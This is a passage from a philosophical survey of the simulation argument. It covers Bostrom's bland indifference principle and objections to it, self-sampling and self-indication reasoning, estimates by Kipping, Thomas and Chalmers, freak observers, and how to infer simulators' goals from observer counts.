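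Since almost nobody is a C-person, almost all simulated people are sumans, and the share of people who are simulated is nearly equal to the share who are sumans. Suppose that more than 90% of people are simulated and more than 85% are sumans. Under the restricted rule, Rat's credence that she is both simulated and a suman must exceed 0.75. But anyone who is both is not a C-person, so her credence that she is a C-person must be below 0.25. This conflicts with her knowledge that she is a C-person.

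A natural repair is to exclude properties to which Rat's knowledge is relevant. Weatherson's third reading excludes any property that Rat knows she could have only if she also had a narrower one. This excludes being a suman, since Rat knows that if she is a suman, she is an unsimulated one. But it also excludes being simulated, since she knows that if she is simulated, she is a simulated C-person, so the rule no longer supports Bostrom's principle.

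The last reading applies the rule to Rat's credences before she has any evidence about herself, which Weatherson finds reasonable. But to reach a conclusion about her present credence, Bostrom must also assume that all of her evidence is probabilistically independent of whether she is simulated. Weatherson thinks people accept this assumption because of a simple fallacy. We have no reason to think that Rat's toe-stubbing evening is more or less probable if she is simulated, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to think it equally probable. If that inference were valid, we could also conclude that the evening is independent of whether she is a suman, which would contradict the first conclusion.

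Weatherson is right about the fallacy, but we have some grounds for choosing between the two conclusions. Suppose that 99% of people are simulated, so that about 99% are sumans. If Rat's evening were independent of being a suman, about 99 of every 100 people who had such evenings would be unsimulated, although only one person in a hundred is. That would require such evenings to be almost 10,000 times as common among unsimulated people as among simulated ones. Ancestor-simulations are supposed to resemble the simulators' own history, including how often people stub their toes. So if the simulations are of this kind, we have a positive reason to think Rat's evening is about equally probable whether or not Rat is simulated.

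Bostrom also needs less than exact independence. If there are a million simulated people for each unsimulated one, the odds are still a thousand to one that Rat is simulated even when her evidence is a thousand times as probable for an unsimulated person as for a simulated one.

Bostrom answered Weatherson in *The Simulation Argument: Reply to Brian Weatherson* (2005). He had from the start limited the principle to people without evidence about which group they belong to, so specific evidence can override the share. If you knew that all simulated people wear black trench coats and saw that you weren't wearing one, you could conclude that you were not simulated, however large the simulated majority.

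A weaker correlation would have a weaker effect. Suppose that 99% of people are simulated, and that 90% of simulated people wear black trench coats but only 1% of unsimulated people do. Unsimulated people are then about ten times as likely as simulated people not to wear one, so if you aren't wearing one, your credence in being simulated should fall from 0.99 to about 0.91.

Trench coats are a fanciful clue, but simulators could easily select for other features. If they were interested only in ancient Rome, nearly everyone who ever lived might be simulated, but your memory of using a telephone would show that you were not simulated. Your own probability should therefore be based on the share of simulated observers among people with evidence like yours, and that share depends on which lives simulators want to create.

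### Whether unsimulated people have better evidence

The comparison so far relies on the assumption that two people with the same experiences have the same evidence. Philosophers who accept *evidential externalism* deny this because they think your evidence depends partly on the world around you, including on differences you cannot detect from the inside. For example, someone who sees a dagger has the dagger's presence as evidence, while someone having an identical hallucination has only the appearance of one.

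If this is right, Weatherson says, an unsimulated person may have evidence that rules out her being simulated. She sees a real dagger, while her simulated counterpart "sim-sees" a simulated one. He cites Timothy Williamson's argument that people do not always know what their evidence is, so the simulated person may not notice that hers is different. Weatherson also gives a version of the argument based on W. V. O. Quine's view that our evidence is the stimulation of our sense organs. If part of Rat's evidence is that light is stimulating her eyes, she is not simulated, because simulated people have no eyes.

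On Chalmers's account of virtual objects, having eyes is less decisive evidence of being unsimulated. If a table in a perfect simulation exists and is made of bits, the same is presumably true of a simulated person's eyes, so she is right when she says "I have eyes". To show that she is unsimulated, Rat would need evidence that her eyes are *not* made of bits, and seeing a dagger doesn't obviously provide it.

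Another difficulty is that learning that the simulated share is high can undermine evidence that would otherwise have been good. Suppose a driver sees a barn from the road and is then told that 99 of every 100 apparent barns in the county are painted fronts. She should no longer be confident that it is a barn, even if it is real. An externalist can accept this and say that she knew it was a barn until she learned about the fronts. Rat seems to be in the same position once she knows that most people like her are simulated.

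Weatherson disagrees. He concludes that Rat can remain very confident that she is unsimulated without violating any norm of reasoning, even if she knows that most people like her are simulated. He does not claim that she must be confident. The barn example makes his conclusion hard to accept for someone who knows the share of people who are simulated. Externalism is more persuasive at an earlier stage, if we have only a speculative argument that the share is high and ordinary perception has already given us good evidence about the world.

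Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, is cautious about using externalism against Elga, because Elga surely rejects it and simply asserting it would beg the question. Weatherson also mentions John Campbell's view that two prisoners looking at duplicate coffee cups have different experiences, because each experience includes a particular cup. If Campbell is right, Elga's principle may be true but almost useless, since Dr. Evil and Dup would not have the same experiences.

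### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson's main objection to Elga is that ignorance cannot justify a precise probability. He distinguishes *risk*, where you have good reason to assign a particular probability, from *uncertainty*, where you don't. You face risk when you bet on a fair roulette wheel, and uncertainty when you consider whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks you are also uncertain, in this sense, about which duplicate you are, and that Elga mistakenly treats this as a case of risk.

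Weatherson represents uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Your credence in a claim is then a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. Symmetry requires only that Dr. Evil assign the same range to being Dr. Evil and to being Dup, so he could treat the two possibilities alike without giving either a credence of exactly one half.

Suppose you are one of 100 duplicates, 99 of whom are simulated. Weatherson's symmetry condition allows the set to include a function that assigns a credence of nearly 1 to your being the unsimulated person, as long as it also includes functions that assign the same credence to your being each of the others. Your credence in being simulated could then range from almost 0 to almost 1, even though you know that 99% of the duplicates are simulated.

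Weatherson uses the same idea against Elga's coma case. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. Her credence that the die landed on two is one sixth. Then she learns that Mack won his bet, so the die landed on two if and only if horse two won the race. Her opinion about the die should now be as uncertain as her opinion about the horse. In the same way, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, and Weatherson thinks Al's uncertainty about who he is spreads to the coin. Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but that doesn't give him a reason to keep it at 0.1.

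The comparison with Jane is less convincing than it looks. Jane's range reflects the many things, such as speed, that might make horse two a likely or unlikely winner. Al has no comparable reason to think he is one duplicate rather than another, because he knows they all have the same thoughts and sensations. The objection is more plausible for people who are merely alike, because we don't know how the simulators' choices relate to the details of our lives. Even so, a range that reaches almost to 0 would make the census practically irrelevant, and few people would dismiss the news that 99% of their duplicates were simulated.

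Weatherson also argues that Elga's principle conflicts with standard probability theory if there are infinitely many duplicates. Suppose Dr. Evil makes one copy of a woman named Morgan for every whole number and writes each copy's number invisibly on her leg. If a copy must give each number the same credence, that credence has to be zero, since infinitely many equal positive credences would add up to more than 1. But infinitely many zeros add up to zero, and standard probability theory requires her credences to add up to 1 because she is certain that she has some number.

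This is a real problem for a principle meant to hold without exception. It also arises for an ordinary lottery with infinitely many tickets, so it may have more to do with even distributions over infinite sets than with duplicates. The problem doesn't affect the step from f_sim to credence if the number of observers is finite. If there are infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated people, Bostrom would first have to say what the simulated share is.

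### The comparison with the doomsday argument

Some people distrust the bland indifference principle because it resembles a premise of the *doomsday argument*, which claims that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. Suppose you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and you are roughly the 100-billionth. If you reason as though you were drawn at random from all humans who will ever live, the probability of having your position is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the larger. The first probability is 1,000 times the second, so your credence in the smaller total rises from 0.5 to about 0.999.

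Bostrom answers that the doomsday argument needs a much stronger premise. In that argument, you reason as if you were a random member of all humans, past, present and future, even though you know that you live in the early twenty-first century. The bland indifference principle applies only to groups that, for all you know, you might belong to. You can reject the idea that you might have been born in the year 5000 and still think that, if most people with your kind of evidence are simulated, you probably are too.

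The two arguments also use your position differently. In the doomsday argument, your place in the order of births changes your credence about how many people will ever live. The bland principle takes the simulated share as given and determines only your credence that you are simulated. In the census example, it leaves your credence of 0.3 that the share is 0.99 unchanged.

Peter Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, accepts that the two arguments share some structure, since both reach a surprising conclusion by reflecting on one's place among several possibilities. But he argues that, because of important differences between them, the simulation argument succeeds and the doomsday argument fails. *Why doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* defends the opposite ranking. It argues that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning have particular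 reason to resist Bostrom's conclusion, and it offers arguments against our being simulated that don't rely on a principle of indifference.

Bostrom's restriction seems enough to show that you can accept the bland principle without accepting the doomsday argument. The restriction doesn't settle whether the fact that you exist, with the evidence you have, should change your credence in different values of f_sim. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions imply different answers.

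## How the probability depends on which worlds and observers are counted

The bland indifference principle gives you a credence only if you know what share of observers are simulated, and nobody does. In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers proposes that your credence should equal the *expected* share, which is the average of the possible shares weighted by their probabilities. But your own existence may be evidence about which possible world is actual, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh that evidence.

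Suppose there are only two possible worlds, and you consider them equally likely before taking your own existence into account. The lonely world contains one observer in your situation, who is unsimulated. The crowded world contains the same observer and 99 simulated ones, all in your situation.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Let the reference class contain only observers in your situation. Then a random member of the class is certain to be in your situation whichever world is actual, so finding yourself in it favours neither world. Your credence in the crowded world stays at 0.5, and your credence in being simulated is

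0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you give a possible world more weight in proportion to how many observers in your situation it contains. The crowded world has 100 of them and the lonely world has one, so your credence in the crowded world rises to 100/101. Your credence in being simulated is then

100/101 × 99/100 = 99/101, or about 0.98

If the crowded world had a billion simulated observers instead of 99, the probability of being simulated would still be just below one half under SSA, but almost 1 under SIA.

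### What is wrong with each assumption

The main objection to SIA comes from Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times more probable. If they ran the experiment anyway and the result favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, he would still be confident of the larger one. Most people find this absurd, but the same weighting towards worlds with more observers raises the credence in our example from 0.495 to 0.98.

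SIA has the advantage of blocking the doomsday argument. If the larger of two possible human populations is 1,000 times the size of the smaller, your early place in the order of births favours the smaller population by a factor of 1,000. SIA exactly cancels this by multiplying the weight of the larger population by 1,000.

SSA's answers depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Suppose both worlds also contain 100 people who know they are *not* in your situation, because they live in the 30th century. If the reference class includes them, 1 observer in 101 is in your situation in the lonely world, compared with 100 in 200 in the crowded one. Finding yourself in your situation then favours the crowded world by about 50 to 1, and your credence in being simulated rises to 0.97.

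Suppose instead that only the crowded world has people in the 30th century, and that it has 9,900 of them, because a civilisation able to run simulations can also support a large population. If the class includes these people, only 1 observer in 100 in the crowded world is in your situation, while every observer in the lonely world is, so your credence in being simulated falls to about 0.01. If the class leaves them out, your credence is 0.495 in both cases.

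### Kipping's model

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer Kipping (2020) argues that the probability that we are simulated is below 50% no matter how many simulations there are. He combines Bostrom's first two claims into one hypothesis, H_P, that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants. The rival hypothesis, H_S, is that a civilisation in base reality creates a batch of simulated realities, some of these create their own, and so on until the computing power runs out. Let N be the total number of simulated realities if H_S is true.

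Kipping gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. His only evidence is that we are thinking beings in some reality or other. This is certain on both hypotheses, so they remain equally probable. If H_P is true, we are not simulated, and if H_S is true, we are simulated with probability N/(N + 1). Therefore

P(simulated) = 1/2 × N/(N + 1)

With N = 99 this gives 0.495, as in the two-world example under SSA. As N grows, the probability approaches one half but never reaches it.

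The ceiling of one half is the prior probability of H_S, so a prior of 0.9 would give a ceiling of 0.9. Kipping treats even odds as the standard choice for someone with no preference between the hypotheses, and notes that one might give H_S less because it is more complex. But even odds depend on how he has grouped the possibilities. If Bostrom's three claims each received a third, the prior of H_S, and so the ceiling, would fall to one third. The same difficulty arose with lengths and volumes in the cube factory example.

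The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the number of observers a hypothesis predicts doesn't affect its probability. Kipping says that counting people instead of realities would make no noticeable difference if the realities have similar populations. That is correct under SSA with a narrow reference class, but not under SIA. With the same even priors and equal populations, SIA gives a probability of N/(N + 2), which exceeds one half when N, the number of simulated realities, is three or more.

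Kipping gets a similar result when he adds the evidence that humanity has not yet created any simulations of this kind. On H_S, his base civilisation creates simulations, so he infers that we can't be that civilisation. This inference seems to confuse not having run simulations *yet* with never running any, since people in base reality before the first simulation wouldn't have created any either.

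### Thomas's argument from the expected ratio

Thomas (2021) points out in *Simulation Expectation* that we have little reason to be confident that most people are simulated. Bostrom himself seems to give this a credence of only about a third, although many people take him to be arguing that we are probably simulated because most people are. And if we are simulated, we know hardly anything about how many people live in base reality.

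Thomas therefore starts instead by supposing that you are *not* simulated. He asks how many simulated people you should then expect for each unsimulated one, counting only people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. If the expected number is high, he argues, you are much more likely to be simulated than not, even if there are probably no simulations at all.

In his example, you think that if you are unsimulated, there is a 0.9 probability that no simulated people exist and a 0.1 probability that there are 100 for each unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Being unsimulated in a world without simulations is nine times as probable as being unsimulated in a world with them, and in a world with them you are 100 times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated. The three possibilities therefore have weights of 9,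 1 and 100. The odds that you are simulated are 100 to 10, so your credence should be about 0.91.

In general, Thomas proves that

odds of being simulated ≥ expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, given that you are unsimulated

The odds may be higher than the ratio because there may also be worlds where everybody on anything like 21st-century Earth is simulated.

The proof doesn't depend on the choice between SSA and SIA, but the forecast used in it does. If you learn that you are unsimulated in the two-world example, SIA implies that your credence in the crowded world should be 0.5. The expected ratio is therefore 49.5 to 1, which gives the familiar probability of 0.98. Under SSA with the narrow reference class, your credence in the crowded world should drop from 0.5 to about 0.01, because an observer in that world would almost certainly have been simulated. The expected ratio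 is then only 0.98 to 1, so the odds are slightly worse than even.

It seems right that an unsimulated person should predict what her descendants will do from what she knows about computers and human motives. If so, Thomas's premise is plausible. Under SSA, by contrast, the mere fact that she is not in a simulation should make her nearly sure that her descendants will never run many simulations, even if her engineers tell her that they are well on the way to doing so. This is very close to doomsday reasoning, so anyone who rejects the doomsday argument has a reason to side with Thomas.

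The drawback is that an improbable hypothesis can determine the result if it involves enough simulated people. For example, a one-in-a-million chance that there are a billion simulated people for each unsimulated one is enough for an expected ratio of 1,000 to one. People who find the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion absurd will probably distrust this reasoning too.

### Chalmers's estimate

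In *Reality+*, Chalmers puts the probability that we are simulated at 25% or more. He bases this estimate on what could prevent simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated ones, and calls each possible obstacle a *sim blocker*. These include Bostrom's two, extinction and lack of interest, as well as the possibilities that simulated people can't be conscious or intelligent, that simulating them takes too much computing power, and that simulators avoid creating conscious ones.

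Chalmers doesn't think any of these is likely enough to make the probability of the hypothesis negligible. He leans towards substrate-independence, and he expects civilisations to run simulations for the same reasons we do, such as science, engineering and prediction. If there is a one-half chance that humanlike simulated people are possible, and a one-half chance that civilisations would create many of them if so, then the chance that civilisations create many of them is a quarter.

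Others assess the blockers differently. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, gives the possibility of conscious humanlike simulated people a probability of only 10%. Schwitzgebel, in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, puts the whole hypothesis at between 0.1% and 1%. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites Bostrom's 2005 figure of about 20%.

On Chalmers's method, doubts about the blockers limit the final answer, because your credence in being simulated can't exceed your credence that simulated people exist. Under SIA, it can end up far above the credence you started with. If you start with a credence of 1% in a world that has a million simulated people in your situation and one unsimulated one, and 99% in a world with only the unsimulated one, your credence in being simulated ends up at about 0.9999. So the disagreement between 1% and 25% matters a great deal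 under SSA but hardly at all under SIA.

The probability also depends on the number of civilisations. Chalmers adds the possible blocker that we are the only humanlike civilisation and happen never to create simulated people. This is easier to believe than a general failure among civilisations to create them, because it requires only one failure. Suppose that each civilisation has an independent 10% chance of running a million simulations of its history. If there is only one civilisation, the expected share of simulated people is about 0.1. If there are a thousand of similar size, about a hundred will run simulations and nearly everyone will be simulated, even though each civilisation's chance of running them is still 10%.

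Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) that nested simulations reduce the share of people who are simulated. Suppose that people in base reality each devote, on average, the computing power of 1,000 brains to running simulations, and that simulated people do the same. Each simulated person then requires the computing power of 1,001 brains, one for herself and 1,000 for the simulations she runs. Base reality can therefore support slightly less than one simulated person for each unsimulated one, and the population shrinks again at each further level. If the hardware also needs two physical operations for every simulated one, each level has less than half the population of the one above, so unsimulated people are in the majority.

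With perfectly efficient hardware, simulated observers could still be a large majority when added up over many levels. The result also assumes that simulators don't step in before the inhabitants are using huge computers of their own, though Bostrom suggests they might. Ancestor-simulations that ended in the 21st century would avoid nearly all of this computation.

### Observers unlike us

Bostrom's formula counts everyone who lives before a civilisation becomes posthuman. Chalmers objects that some of these people, such as those in the distant past, may have had experiences quite unlike ours, and that some unsimulated people in posthuman times may have experiences very like ours. Posthumans might re-enact human history with living people on other planets, or build robots with humanlike minds. These unsimulated people could outnumber the simulated ones, so the argument needs the extra assumption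 that simulating a human life takes far fewer resources than producing one physically.

It is harder to decide whether to count observers who are nothing like us. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that if simulations are nested, most observers will live near the bottom of the hierarchy, in worlds whose computers are too weak to run many simulations. The simulation argument would then imply that we should expect to live in such a world. But our world seems to allow very powerful computers, so Carroll concludes that the reasoning must be flawed.

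Chalmers replies that the simulation argument concerns only observers with experiences like ours, including the experience of a world that permits large computers. He compares Carroll's reasoning to an argument that ants can't be conscious because, if they were, nearly all conscious beings would be ants or simpler creatures, and we would be extremely atypical. Both arguments assume that we should expect to be typical of all conscious beings and should reject any theory that makes us atypical.

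The reply works if you keep the reference class narrow. If you use SSA with a class that includes all conscious beings, you can't ignore the impoverished worlds, because every theory that fills the universe with them makes your own position less probable. You also have to take the ant argument seriously, which is a good reason not to use that class. Bostrom thinks it is unclear whether any principle of indifference applies to observers with very different experiences, and he focused on ancestor-simulations partly because the method is more solid for them.

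Limiting the reference class to people very like us raises its own difficulty, which Thomas illustrates with the size of the universe. We ordinarily think we know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Few simulations would contain such a universe, since it takes less computation to simulate the inhabited part and make the rest look right. If the reference class includes only people whose world really is vast and mostly lifeless, few of its members are simulated. If the class is not limited in this way, our knowledge that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless is further evidence that we are not simulated.

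Someone who thinks that evidence consists only of how things appear can avoid the dilemma, because a simulated universe can look as vast as a real one. Thomas does not want to rely on that view. He suggests that a high expected ratio of simulated people may prevent you from knowing that the universe is as large as it looks, but admits that he lacks a compelling argument for this. Kipping calculates that running simulations ourselves would make it more likely that we are in one, but Thomas denies that it would have to.

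### Freak observers

In some cosmological theories, the universe lasts forever and never cools completely. Random fluctuations would then eventually assemble every possible arrangement of matter, including brains with false memories of lives like yours. Physicists call these brains *Boltzmann brains*, and philosophers also call them *freak observers*. Over time, they would vastly outnumber ordinary people.

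*Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (Crawford, 2013) uses freak observers to construct a parallel to the simulation argument. If most observers with your experiences are freak observers, the same reasoning implies that you are probably one. Hardly anyone is willing to accept this conclusion, and it conflicts with the conclusion that you are probably simulated. Crawford also rejects the basic reasoning that the two arguments share.

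A common reply is that the parallel argument counts against the cosmology instead. Most freak observers would have brief, chaotic experiences, so if the reference class includes them all, such a theory makes experiences as orderly as ours extraordinarily improbable. The physicist Don Page takes this as strong evidence that the universe will not last forever. An online essay, *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)*, compares him to the presumptuous philosopher because he too draws a conclusion about the universe only from how many observers a theory implies. The essay suggests that SSA may avoid the problem if there is a legitimate reason to exclude Boltzmann brains from the reference class.

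Carroll rejects these theories for a different reason, which Chalmers adopts. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of telescopes and physics textbooks arose by chance and are no evidence for any cosmology. So if you infer from a theory that you are a Boltzmann brain, you lose your reason to believe the theory and can't stably hold both beliefs.

This seems the better reply, because it lets us keep indifference between observers with the same experiences. It also shows where Crawford's parallel fails. Someone in a faithful ancestor-simulation has memories and scientific evidence that largely reflect the world her simulators copied, so she can conclude that she is simulated without losing her grounds for thinking so. The parallel is much closer for simulations that started a moment ago with invented memories.

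Even if freak observers existed, they would not change the odds between being simulated and being an ordinary unsimulated person. Suppose that 99 simulated people, one ordinary person and 9,900 freak observers all have your experiences. Your credence in being simulated is about 0.01, but you are still 99 times as likely to be simulated as to be the ordinary person. Thomas's conclusion is only about that comparison, and he sets freak observers aside.

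### Infinite worlds

If the universe contains infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, the simulated share is undefined, because you could list them with 99 simulated people for each unsimulated one, or the other way round, without leaving anybody out. Thomas avoids the problem by assuming his reference class is finite. Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, says he has no prior over chains of simulations within simulations, partly because of the infinities involved.

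Bostrom proposes measuring the simulated share of observations as a density. He draws a sphere around a point in spacetime, calculates what fraction of the observations inside it belong to simulated people, and lets the sphere grow without limit. If the fraction approaches 0.99, for example, we can treat 0.99 as the simulated share. For people in a simulation, the sphere is centred on the computer in base reality that ultimately runs the simulation, and it grows through base reality.

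The fraction may not converge as the sphere grows, since simulated people might predominate at one scale and unsimulated people at the next, without end. Using densities also doesn't remove freak observers such as Boltzmann brains. If ordinary life exists only during an early period of the universe, a growing sphere takes in more and more of the empty ages that follow, and Boltzmann brains eventually make up nearly all the observers in it. Leuenberger's *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2017) uses no sphere and instead weights each observer according to the length of the shortest computer program that can pick out her experiences.

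Bostrom argues that science needs such a measure whether or not anyone runs simulations. In a large enough universe, somebody makes each possible observation, if only through hallucination or a faulty instrument. Suppose one theory implies that nearly all astronomers measure the value we measured, and another implies that only a few deluded ones do. If the reference class includes only observers in exactly our situation, SSA gives no reason to favour the first theory, because both theories imply that such observers exist. To count our measurement as evidence, we have to consider how common it is among a wider class of observers. But the answer of 0.495 in the two-world example depended on a narrow class.

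## How to infer a simulator's goals from the number of observers it creates

The bland indifference principle suggests a way to infer what a simulator wants. Suppose that nothing you know sets you apart from the other simulated observers with your evidence. Then, if you are simulated, your credence that your simulator has a particular goal should equal the share of those observers that simulators with that goal created.

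Let s_g be the share of simulators who have goal g, and let n_g be the average number of observers with your evidence that each of them creates. Then

P(goal g | you are simulated) = s_g n_g / (the sum of s_h n_h over every goal h)

In an example with invented numbers, there are 1,000 simulators. Historians make up 60% of them, and each creates 10 observers with your evidence. Entertainers make up 39% and create one each. The remaining 1% want to forecast how rival civilisations will behave, and create 10,000 each.

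| Goal | Simulators | Observers with your evidence | Your credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 600 | 6,000 | 5.6% |
| Entertainment | 390 | 390 | 0.4% |
| Forecasting rivals | 10 | 100,000 | 94% |

In this example, most simulated observers are in forecasters' simulations, even though most simulators are historians. Similarly, many employees work for large companies, although most companies are small. Your simulator's most probable goal can therefore be one that very few simulators have.

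The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If each forecaster created 100 observers instead of 10,000, your credence in forecasting would fall from 94% to about 14%, and history would become the most likely goal, at 81%. The effect would be about the same if one simulator in 10,000 were a forecaster instead of one in 100.

Nobody knows how many observers simulators with different goals would create. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* doubts that anyone can meaningfully estimate how many simulations willing civilisations would run, but maintains that even conservative estimates make it highly probable that we are simulated. A conservative estimate may be enough to support that conclusion, because only the total has to be large. But it doesn't help us infer the simulators' goals, because for that we need to compare the numbers for each goal.

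The formula also assumes the shares are known. If you are unsure whether forecasters exist at all, the weight you give them depends on whether you accept SSA or SIA.

### Counting observers or counting runs

In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues assume that the probability of being in a given type of simulation is proportional to how often simulators run it. They then guess how many simulations would be run for each goal. They guess between ten and some thousands for confining a new AI to a virtual world, and "just a few" for helping an AI work out human values. They guess perhaps trillions of simulations of a civilisation building its first general AI, partly because the simulators might want to leave every dangerous AI unsure whether it is simulated.

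If one goal requires trillions of runs and another only a few, the number of simulators with each goal hardly matters. The inferred goal then depends almost entirely on guesses about how many runs each goal requires, and Turchin and colleagues do not derive those guesses from anything.

The number of runs can also be misleading, because n_g is the product of three numbers: the runs, the conscious observers in each run, and the fraction of those observers who have your evidence. A simulation meant to make an AI doubt its situation has to convince the AI, but it may contain no conscious humans. A trillion such runs could therefore add nothing to n_g, while one faithful rerun of history contains billions of conscious humans.

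It is also debatable whether every observer should count equally. Turchin and colleagues consider weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses. In principle, engineers could split a computer that runs one mind into two thinner ones that each run the same mind on half the energy, and it seems odd that this should double the mind's weight. With energy weighting, a simulated person whose computer is a million times as efficient as a brain counts for a millionth of an unsimulated person. A billion such people would still outweigh one unsimulated person by 1,000 to 1. But your credence in each goal would then depend on how much energy its simulators use, so they could not make their goal more probable by running more people on the same energy.

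### The proposed goals

*Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (Katsamakas, 2024) observes that the motives for running a simulation are mainly unexplored. When asked why posthumans would bother, Bostrom (2001) replied on a mailing list that they might do it out of curiosity, for art, out of nostalgia, to role-play a historical figure, to study alternative histories, or to give ill or uploaded people a home. He added that simulators might reward virtue so that people who can't tell whether they are simulated have an extra reason to behave well. Many later proposals develop ideas from this list.

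**Research.** In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson expects some of our descendants to simulate the past to learn what happened, or what would have happened under other conditions. Turchin and colleagues add that even a civilisation with no interest in its own past could simulate many possible civilisations if it sees no others in the sky, to estimate how common they are and what destroys them.

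The online essay *Our Reality* attributes a similar project to a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined superintelligent AI that uses everything it can reach to pursue one arbitrary goal. Such an AI would want to know which rivals it will meet as it spreads through space, so it would simulate species like ours to find out what kinds of AI they tend to build. The essay explicitly assumes that we are more likely to be in a simulation run by someone who creates many simulations, and this AI might command the resources of thousands of galaxies.

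Forecasting is a reason to run many simulations. A forecaster could need about 10,000 independent runs to estimate the share of civilisations that will build a hostile AI to within one percentage point, just as a pollster could need about 10,000 respondents for that precision. An estimate to within a tenth of a percentage point could require about a million runs.

But the runs need not contain anyone conscious. A reader of *Our Reality* objects that engineers do not simulate cars molecule by molecule, and that a forecaster could use the same resources to run a far larger number of crude models that predict well enough. The essay accepts that efficient simulations might have no conscious inhabitants. It also accepts that superintelligent AIs might be able to predict one another without simulations, or might expect never to meet.

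In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) thinks it more than 90% probable that, if nothing halts technological progress, people will run thousands of large social simulations within a century for research, entertainment or economic purposes. He thinks it only about 60% probable that simulations of that size with conscious minds will become feasible. Even if simulated minds come to outnumber humans, he expects most large social simulations to contain none.

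Hanson extrapolates from the simulations people make now and concludes that our descendants will create perhaps the vast majority of their historical simulations for stories and amusement. Turchin and colleagues also note that most of today's simulations, such as films and games, are for entertainment, but they suspect that most people's lives are too boring to make a good game.

Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that posthumans would run ancestor-simulations for research or entertainment. They may be so far beyond us intellectually that the simulations would teach them almost nothing. They may also see recreation as an inefficient way to get pleasure, since they could stimulate the brain's reward centres directly.

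Even if most simulators are entertainers, the simulations might be tiny. Hanson imagines one that lets a future guest attend a party at the turn of the millennium. It lasts one night and contains only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. When the guest goes for a walk, the program might erase the people at the party and create people in the street.

Small simulations could still create many observers if they sold well. Katsamakas distinguishes an organisation that runs a simulation as an internal project from one that sells access as a service or opens a platform on which others can build. He does not count observers, but the choice among these models affects how many there would be. A museum might need only one exhibit, while a company that sold each of a billion customers a simulated party with 50 conscious guests would create 50 billion people.

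Katsamakas's claim that every simulation must have a business justification is less convincing. He argues that even an advanced civilisation will want to use its resources productively as long as it seeks further growth. But an individual might run a simulation out of grief or curiosity. Katsamakas also suggests that a simulation lasting fifteen billion years would be such a poor use of time that the age of our universe may be evidence against the simulation hypothesis. This assumes that the simulators ran all of those years and that doing so took them a long time.

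**Art, nostalgia and a home for minds.** Art and nostalgia explain why someone would make one simulation, but not thousands. A home for minds might also need only one run. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent AI could resurrect the dead by using surviving records to simulate the whole world they lived in, and that one correct simulation would be enough.

Turchin and colleagues also describe an AI that runs many copies of the same lives, so that most of your duplicates are in its care rather than under a cruel simulator's control. If a cruel simulator responded by making more copies, the result would be like Elga's brain race, and n_g would depend on who had more computing power. They question whether the plan is feasible or desirable.

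### Why Bostrom chose ancestor-simulations

The method is more reliable for ancestor-simulations partly because they copy real history, so people with your evidence should be about as common in them as among the originals. You only need to know how many such simulations there are. An artist's simulation might contain nobody with evidence like yours, or only such people, and we can't tell which.

Bostrom accepts that simulators might create people very unlike their own ancestors, in worlds very unlike their own, and that we might be such people. He doesn't see how to estimate the probability that our simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives. His focus on ancestor-simulations is therefore not evidence that most simulators are interested in their ancestors.

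Critics reply that this focus makes it easy to assume that simulators have human motives. Turchin and colleagues propose a "Universal" simulation argument, in which anyone could be the simulator. Human game designers create dragons, which never existed in our history, and a non-human civilisation could likewise simulate humans. Even if humanity died out or our descendants all refused to run simulations, others could still simulate us. Turchin and colleagues conclude that our simulators are probably aliens.

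Bostrom answers the question about aliens partly by definition. He calls whichever civilisation built the computer our "home" civilisation, although its members might resemble some extraterrestrial species more than they resemble us. We can't infer what they want from this definition.

The criticism only slightly weakens the simulation argument, because Bostrom's second claim already covers the possibility that mature civilisations have lost the human wish to run ancestor-simulations. It is a stronger objection to the reasoning of anyone who concludes that she is simulated and then assumes that her simulators are curious descendants of people like her. The simulation argument supports that assumption only if ancestor-simulations contain most of the simulated observers with her evidence.

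Forecasters who wanted an accurate sample of civilisations would need simulated people who are typical of those who evolve naturally, so evidence like yours should again be about as common in their simulations as in base reality. We would then mostly be uncertain about how many simulations they run and whether anyone in them is conscious.

### Simulations with few conscious people

Turchin and colleagues also conclude that simulations that centre on one person and need little computing power should be the most common kind. They note that simulating a single mind might take 10^15 to 10^20 operations per second, while simulating every atom in the observable universe might take more than 10^80.

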